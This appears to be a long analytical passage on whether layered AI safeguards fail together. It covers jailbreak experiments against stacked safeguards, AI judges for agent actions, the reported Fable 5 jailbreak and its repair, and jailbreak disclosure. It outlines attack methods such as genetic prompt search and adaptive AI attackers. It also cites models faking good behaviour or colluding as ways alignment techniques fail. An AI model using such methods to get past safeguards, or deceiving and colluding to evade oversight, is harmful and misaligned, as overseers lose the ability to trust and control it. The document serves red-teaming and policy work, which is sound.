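Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. They had originally drawn a modest conclusion from their test of one small program, writing that the method might still work, though less well than it would if the versions failed independently.

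In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used the same specification, five coding tools, models from several companies and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Programs from different tools and in different languages often failed on exactly the same tests.

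Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful, because majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. This comparison makes voting look better than it was, because one program caused 56% of all the failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. The researchers also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But 10,296 trios could not fail, because they contained at least two of the 27 programs that had no failures. Of the other 7,000 trios, only 1,548, or 22%, never failed.

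A larger study also supports caution. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave twelve models 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, that share fell to 24%. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

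Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. This is a problem for safeguards because attackers deliberately look for unusual inputs. Voting also differs from stacking because a majority can overrule one bad program, whereas a single overcautious layer can refuse a request in most stacks.

### Seven safeguards on one model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) looked for correlated failures in AI safeguards. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and tried to make it comply with 100 harmful requests. Their main attack was a genetic search, which recombines sentences that frame the request, keeps the most promising prompts and repeats. They aimed it at each safeguard separately and ran everything three times from different random starting points. Later they used a second attack, in which an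 AI model reads Vicuna's reply and rewrites its own prompt.

| Safeguard | How it works | Genetic search succeeds | AI attacker succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | A separate AI model classifies requests and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Perturbation vote | Changes some characters in several copies of the request and follows the majority of the answers | 65% | 19% | 20% |
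| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Middle probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's middle layers | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early probe | Does the same in an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | Blocks text with odd surface patterns | 74% | 24% | 8% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that people often confuse:

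- **Same behaviors.** If an attacker tailors a prompt to each safeguard, do the same harmful requests succeed against both?
- **Same inputs.** Does one prompt get past both safeguards?
- **Whole stack.** How often does an attacker beat all the safeguards running together?

The formula for two layers applies only to whether both safeguards fail on the same input. An attacker might have one prompt for bomb instructions that gets past a filter but not a guard model, and another that gets past the guard model but not the filter. The two safeguards would then fail on the same behavior, but using them together would block both prompts.

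On behaviors, the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model had correlations of 0.488 to 0.646, and none was distinguishable from the baseline with no safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured that baseline by running the same attack twice on Vicuna alone, and the two sets of successes had an average correlation of 0.620. Five pairs exceeded this average, by 0.026 at most, while the baseline itself varied from 0.564 to 0.658 between runs. Much of the agreement between safeguards seems to come from the requests, since some are easy to get Vicuna to comply with and others are hard. Allowing for that difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation among the 15 pairs.

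Putting 0.620 into the formula would be a mistake, because the figure describes which behaviors an attacker can eventually obtain using a different prompt each time. The result also doesn't prove whether the safeguards are independent, and with only 100 behaviors the experiment could easily have missed a modest shared weakness.

Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from their searches and tried every safeguard on all of them. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none, so their failures had a correlation of 1, as would those of any two safeguards that block nothing. The anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30, and the guard model 786.

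### The assembled stack

All seven safeguards together let through 7 of 300 attempts, compared with 9 for the guard model alone. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment showed no detectable benefit from adding the other six.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked a stack of six safeguards that left out the guard model. The attack success rate was 57%, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. It would have been 47% if attacks on the stack had succeeded only for behaviors that had got past each of the six safeguards separately.

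A company that multiplied the six success rates would have predicted about 14%. Most of that error comes from counting Vicuna's own resistance six times. The model withstood 26% of the attempts without any safeguard, and each of the six rates includes that resistance. A regulator could make the same mistake with any set of separately tested layers unless it also asked for results without safeguards.

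The guard model let through 19% of the AI attacker's attempts, compared with 3% of the genetic search's, even though the AI attacker tried about one thirtieth as many prompts. The guard model made little difference against the AI attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of its attempts still failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. The genetic search wraps a request in framing sentences that the guard model classifies as a jailbreak, whereas the AI attacker rewrites the request so that it looks harmless.

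The refusal prompt, by contrast, was useless against the genetic search but cut the AI attacker's success from 22% to 7%. Two safeguards can be worth combining because they stop different attackers, and this is probably the experiment's best argument for layers. The correlations between pairs of safeguards under a single attack don't reveal this benefit.

The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. Run separately, the safeguards refused 60 of the 100 between them. The other 23 refusals appeared only when the safeguards ran together, because the refusal prompt and the perturbation vote both change what the model generates. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398. These refusal rates are too high for a commercial service, although ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals because the test sets contain requests that resemble harmful ones.

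Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work on Llama 2, another model from 2023, which refuses more readily. The stack without the guard model again let through more attempts than expected from its parts, 6.3% instead of 1.3%. Most other comparisons failed because the attacks rarely succeeded and the full stack refused every harmless request. Correlation is hard to measure when safeguards almost never fail, which will be a problem for anyone testing the layered defenses of companies such as Anthropic. Those defenses are also much stronger than the ones in this experiment, so the percentages don't apply to them.

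### Two AI judges or one judge and a list of rules

Newer results suggest that layers of different kinds can fail almost independently. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. One was a list of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and four were AI models acting as judges. Yang tested them on 1,119 actions, including 560 that they were supposed to block.

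| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted for both | Measured for both | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |

The last column is Yang's own measure: the number of independent layers, each as good as the average member of the pair, that would miss as much as the pair did. Yang divides the logarithm of the measured joint miss rate by the logarithm of the average miss rate (a geometric mean). For the two judges, that is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3. For the example of two layers that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.6, the result is only 1.2.

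Buying the judges from different companies barely helped. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek together counted as 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

Improving a layer didn't always improve the stack either. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the share of dangerous actions that the rules missed fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But any three judges together already caught everything the new rules caught, so the new rules added no protection to a stack with three judges. A regulator that rated each layer separately would still have recorded an improvement.

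The original fixed rules missed 53% of one set of actions they weren't designed for. Yang also didn't test the safeguards against an attacker who adapted to them, and anyone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without such an attacker, Yang could not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently, only that the tests detected no correlation. On another research team's collection of risky commands, the rules and judges were about halfway between failing independently and failing together completely.

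### Training techniques that share failure conditions

The same question arises for alignment techniques, the methods developers use to give a model goals that lead it to behave well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together.

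If there is a 1% chance that a shared cause defeats every safeguard, the chance that all of them fail is at least 1%, however many there are. *SAGE* (2026) proves a version of this limit for stacks of safeguards and concludes that developers have to reduce the shared cause itself.

Dung and Mai looked for common causes by checking seven techniques against seven conditions:

- Developers won't accept the cost of safety.
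- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early to fake good behavior.
- AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favors the ones they prefer | 5 |
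| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A capable model learns from a weaker supervisor | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter the model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
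| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization share five of these conditions. They are also the techniques that fit most easily into how companies train models today. Debate and representation engineering share only one, the failure of good behavior to carry over, so Dung and Mai recommend studying whether developers can combine the two.

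The table is a useful list of risks, but it can't be used to calculate ρ. Each entry is a yes-or-no judgment by two authors, who call their analysis exploratory. The table also counts every condition equally, although one with a 1% chance of arising can add at most one percentage point to the chance that two techniques fail together, and one with a 50% chance could add up to 50.

Some of Dung and Mai's judgments are also doubtful, because their table doesn't match their text. In the table, they treat neither faked good behavior nor collusion as a failure condition for iterated amplification, but in the text they write that AIs working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. Counting those two would give the technique four failure conditions instead of two. They also mark sudden or extreme capabilities as unclear for Scientist AI in the table but describe them as a failure condition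 in the text.

Unwillingness to pay differs from the other six conditions because it stops a company from using a technique at all. A legal requirement could remove this condition. The ten-layer calculation assumes that developers can use all the techniques together, but Dung and Mai doubt this for some of the seven techniques they examine. They also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, so their table can't show whether those would catch problems that training missed.

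### What a firm should have to show

A company that claims to have five layers of safeguards may have five products that together stop no more attacks than one would. The most direct test is to attack the whole stack, then remove one layer and attack again. The layer's contribution is the set of attacks that succeed only when it is missing. By that measure, six of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards would have added almost nothing against the genetic search.

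Testing with one kind of attack isn't enough, since the guard model looked excellent against the genetic search but nearly useless against the AI attacker. The attackers should also be free to adapt to the full stack. A regulator should also ask for the stack's false refusals, measured with every layer running, because adding up each layer's false refusals would have missed more than a quarter of the total in that experiment.

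Testers can check whether two layers fail independently by running both on the same harmful requests and dividing the share that both miss by the product of their individual miss rates. The ratio is about 1 if the layers are independent. It was 4.7 for Yang's two judges and 0.9 for the rules and one judge. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio for an AI that writes code and another that checks it, and argues that independence is a property of the pair that nobody can infer from who built each part. A company could still disclose shared base models and training data so that testers know which pairs to examine first.

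Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. On a test with four choices, two models picking wrong answers at random would match about 33% of the time.

The company should also have to state what counts as a catch. One of Yang's judges often referred dangerous actions to a human. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a referral counts as stopping the action and 9.8% if it doesn't. The lower figure is fair only if a person reviews the referrals. The test results should record which model version answered each request. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version handled 50 of the 112 batches.

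These tests are practical when the layers fail fairly often. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, a test with 500 requests should produce about 5 joint misses if they are independent and 32 if their correlation is 0.6. Very rare failures require far larger tests. If each layer misses one request in 1,000, a company might multiply these rates and claim that the pair misses one in a million, but testers would need about three million requests with no joint misses to support that. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires. A regulator should therefore accept only the failure rate that testers have measured for a stack, even when multiplication gives a much lower one.

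## Repairing a broken safeguard, and what coordination costs

The damage from a broken safeguard depends on how many services rely on it and how long they stay exposed. When a shared safeguard breaks, every service that uses it is exposed at once, but a single repair can also fix them all. It is hard to judge whether the faster repair makes up for the wider failure, because companies rarely describe their repairs in public. The best-documented repair so far is the one Anthropic made in June 2026 under pressure from the US government.

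### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards. Only a small group of trusted organizations could use Mythos. When Fable's classifiers detect a risky request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said this would happen in less than 5% of sessions on average. The company had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that, the day after the release, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger the switch.

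Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

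The two sides described the danger very differently. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

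Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. The company later tested weaker models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

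Anthropic had a lot to gain from that result, but the result has some outside support. The security specialist Katie Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's request, without payment, and saw "the model working as intended", according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). The public evidence therefore favors Anthropic's view of how serious the reported findings were. It is weaker on what the technique might have done with harder targets, because the comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in the report.

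Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behavior that Amazon had reported. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, but training the classifier may have taken much less time, since talks with the government went on throughout.

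### Why this was almost a required classifier

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited when he lifted the controls. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. None of these commitments mentions a classifier. But Anthropic could hardly have removed its new classifier a week later, because Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls and the classifier was the company's main answer to the problem that had caused them.

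The arrangement still differed from a mechanism mandate. It applied to one company, so it didn't give attackers a target shared across the industry, and Anthropic remained free to replace the classifier with something better. It was closer to a performance mandate with an unwritten standard. A company in that position has good reason to block more than it needs to, because it can't tell how much will satisfy the government.

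If twenty services had shared Fable's classifier, the same order could have taken them all offline, and the same retrained classifier could have restored them. With twenty different classifiers, the government would first have had to find out which ones the technique could beat. Some services would probably have stayed open, and customers could have moved to them.

### What the repair did to harmless requests

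Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* measured part of the resulting loss in performance. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, the repaired Fable solved 54.8% of tasks on the first attempt, roughly 10 percentage points fewer than in June. Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when the classifier blocks a request, solved 45.3%, so the repair removed about half of Fable's lead on that test. Results on professional-services tasks hardly changed.

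Reducing false refusals in biology took longer. Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. On August 7, two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. The company had rewritten the rules that define harmful and harmless content, asked outside experts to comment, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

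An emergency repair can be quick because a developer can just block more requests. Restoring the distinction between harmless and dangerous requests takes more work. If twenty services shared a classifier, an overly broad repair would affect all their users, who would have no better service to switch to. But the two months of careful revision would have to happen only once.

### What happened after the repair

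Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI didn't find one in its July tests either. But skilled attackers had made some progress. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

There was a public claim in June, separate from Amazon's report, that a hacker had jailbroken Fable soon after launch. Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

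Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reported on September 1 that the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. It also announced a policy change that would let anyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, which is most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The government had treated this as a national security problem less than three months earlier. The change fits Anthropic's view that the June findings were minor, and it shows how quickly a rule that named the June classifier would have gone out of date.

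Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and that vetted organizations can apply to use Mythos. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace.

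None of this rules out the possibility that someone has a serious jailbreak for Fable. Criminals have no reason to announce one, and many researchers who find jailbreaks aren't allowed to.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, developed with feedback from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

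- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks the technique works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can learn the technique

The total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if they think the formula underestimates the danger, for example because no repair is possible soon, but they can't lower it. If capability gain scores zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

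Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before the flaw was known, a jailbreak that let a model find it would have scored high. It would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw.

On this scale, the June jailbreak would rate CJS-0 if weaker models could do everything it made possible, as Anthropic said. If it opened the full abilities of Mythos, as officials said, it would score near the top on the first two criteria. Testers can settle much of this disagreement by giving other models the same tasks. But it matters who does the testing, and Anthropic proposed the scale just after a dispute that Anthropic would win under the scale's first criterion.

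CNAS proposed a different set of four criteria before the controls were lifted. One of them, like Anthropic's first criterion, is whether attackers could get the same capability elsewhere, and this overlap suggests that Anthropic's criterion is reasonable. Another, depth, separates jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that keep working through long agent tasks. CNAS would have two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry.

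Neither set of criteria directly measures how many services a jailbreak affects. Someone grading a break in a shared safeguard would have to add that measure, since a moderate jailbreak that works on twenty services may do more harm than a serious one that works on one.

In late November, Anthropic's page still called the scale an early draft. It covers only cyber jailbreaks.

### Reporting a jailbreak to someone who can fix it

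A maintainer can't repair a flaw that nobody reports. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes three problems with reporting. Many developers offer no official way to submit a jailbreak. Those that do usually require a nondisclosure agreement, which can bar the researcher from telling governments or other developers. Developers also judge for themselves how severe each report is, often by criteria they don't publish.

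When the article appeared in August, only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from the programs they use to accept other security reports. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

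Google holds that disclosure programs don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work by people from several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and the June repair supports their view, at least for a narrow jailbreak. They also suggest that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue for negligence.

The best channel Barton-Cooper and Gleave found was the one Anthropic created for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the June dispute. Researchers don't have to sign a nondisclosure agreement, they may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies. The channel doesn't pay, and Anthropic's program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks remained confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the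 two programs cover equally severe risks.

Two people who test AI safeguards want every developer to publish its grading criteria, accept reports all year and narrow its nondisclosure agreements. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak and notify all affected companies and governments at the same time, keeping the details secret for a limited period while repairs are made. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. Both testers would benefit from easier reporting, but the incidents they describe are specific enough to take seriously.

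These problems weaken one of the claimed advantages of a shared safeguard. A common classifier gives researchers a single maintainer to contact, but that helps little if the maintainer ignores reports or keeps them secret. A clearinghouse could give services with different safeguards much of the same benefit by sending each jailbreak to all of them as a test case, although each company would still have to build its own repair.

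### A faulty update and four screening tools

An update system that can repair every customer's software at once can also break it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers an update describing new suspicious behavior to look for. According to the company's root cause analysis, the update used 21 inputs, but CrowdStrike's program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, it crashed Windows. Tests hadn't caught the mistake because the test versions of the update accepted anything for the 21st input.

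Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update, which involved no attacker, crashed 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers had to be fixed by hand, and it took until July 29 for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online. CrowdStrike had designed this kind of update to reach customers quickly because attackers move quickly. Fast updates to a shared classifier are desirable for the same reason.

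A faulty classifier update would be easier to reverse, since the classifier runs on servers that companies control. It could still make twenty services refuse nearly everything, or nearly nothing, for several hours. The obvious precaution is to install each update on one service first, and CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases. Waiting 12 hours before updating the other nineteen adds little to a ten-day repair.

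DNA screening shows how a group of different safeguards can be repaired together. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether customers are requesting dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern and tested whether four screening tools would recognize the results (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Science, October 2025). They did this entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins.

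The four tools differed widely, and one missed most of the redesigned sequences. The researchers warned the tools' makers confidentially and spent about ten months on repairs before publishing. Three of the four tools were patched. Afterwards, the tools caught an average of about 97% of the redesigned sequences judged most likely to work like the originals.

Having several tools helped, because the better ones already caught many sequences that the worst one missed. But a malicious customer could have looked for a company that used the worst one. To repair the tools, the researchers had to contact every maker and give them all the same test material. Even then the repair was uneven, and it took far longer than Anthropic's repair of a single classifier. The comparison is rough, since the DNA researchers had to define a new kind of threat and agree on how to handle dangerous data, while Anthropic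 was blocking one known technique.

### The costs on each side

Requiring one design saves duplicated work but makes every mistake more widespread. Requiring several has roughly the opposite effect.

| | One shared design | Several designs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Each update needs one set of tests | Each design needs its own tests |
| Repair | One repair works everywhere | Some maintainers repair later than others |
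| Sharing findings | Attack examples and repairs are both reusable | Attack examples are reusable, but repairs often aren't |
| False refusals | Every service makes the same mistakes | Users can switch, but less refined designs may refuse more |
| Faulty updates | Every service may fail | Only some services fail |
| Official shutdown | All services may close | Services with unaffected designs can stay open |

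These costs assume that each service runs one design instead of stacking several.

### When a second design pays

In the earlier break-even example, an attacker spends $600,000 to break a design and gains $50,000 from each of twenty services. To include repair time, suppose each service takes ten days to notice and repair the break, and the attacker gains $5,000 a day from it until then. All the figures are invented.

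With one shared design, the attacker earns 20 × $5,000 = $100,000 a day and recovers the $600,000 after six days. If the maintainer can reliably repair the shared design in less than six days, the attack is unprofitable even without any variety in designs.

With two designs on ten services each, the attacker earns $50,000 × (1 + t) a day, where t is the transfer rate, and recovers the cost in 12 ÷ (1 + t) days.

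| Transfer rate (t) | Days until the attack pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 |

If attacks never transfer, adding a second design deters this attacker as much as halving the repair time. But a second design can also slow repairs. If two maintainers need 12 days where one needed 10, the attacker breaks even when no attacks transfer and profits if any do. In general, two designs reduce the attacker's gain only if their repairs take less than 2 ÷ (1 + t) times as long as repairs to a shared design, where t is the transfer rate. At a transfer rate of 0.6, the benefit disappears if repairs take at least 25% longer.

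Some attacks will succeed even when they don't pay, for instance because a hobbyist publishes a jailbreak. For these, the regulator can compare the losses that a second design prevents with what it costs to coordinate. A plausible yearly coordination cost might consist of:

- $720,000 to test the second design 12 times, at the $60,000 per expert test assumed earlier
- about $180,000 for extra false refusals, if the second design wrongly refuses one more request in 1,000, its ten services each handle a million requests a day, and each refusal costs the user five cents
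- $100,000 for passing findings between the two maintainers

This comes to about $1 million a year. Let b be the number of successful breaks per year, N the number of services, d the daily loss per service, and R₁ and R₂ the repair times with one design and with two. A second design is worth its coordination cost C if

b × N × d × (R₁ − R₂(1 + t)/2) > C

Suppose there are four breaks a year either way, victims lose what attackers gain, and repairs take ten days with one design and 12 with two. The shared design then leads to losses of $4 million a year. Two designs give these results:

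| Transfer rate (t) | Yearly losses | Net benefit after coordination costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
| 0.25 | $3.0 million | Zero |
| 0.5 | $3.6 million | −$0.6 million |
| 0.75 | $4.2 million | −$1.2 million |

The second design is worthwhile only if fewer than one attack in four transfers. If both designs took ten days to repair, the limit would rise to one in two. Most transfer rates measured on text are above one in four, though they are only rough proxies.

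Coordination costs matter less as the harm grows. If each day of exposure cost $50,000 per service instead of $5,000, the second design would be worth its cost up to a transfer rate of about 0.63. That limit cannot exceed 0.67 in this example, however large the harm, because at that rate the slower repairs cancel the whole benefit of variety. For the most dangerous misuse, a regulator should therefore worry much more about transfer rates and repair times than about the cost of extra tests.

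Variety does worse when the attacker needs only one vulnerable service. With one design, four breaks a year that each take ten days to repair leave at least one service vulnerable for up to 40 days. With two designs and 12-day repairs, four breaks raise that total to as many as 48 days.

Faster detection may be a better use of the money than a second design. In the example with one shared design, each day cut from the repair time saves 4 × 20 × $5,000 = $400,000 a year. Cutting three days would save $1.2 million a year, twice the net benefit of a second design with no transfer.

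*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes one way to detect misuse sooner. After Claude answers, it receives a short instruction to judge whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

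A 1% error rate would be a problem if every flag blocked a user. If 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful, the method would flag about 780 of them along with nearly 10,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false. This is much less of a problem when the flags are used to choose what people should review first. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers. They don't say how many days it saved. The method also relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to fool, so both may sometimes fail on the same conversations.
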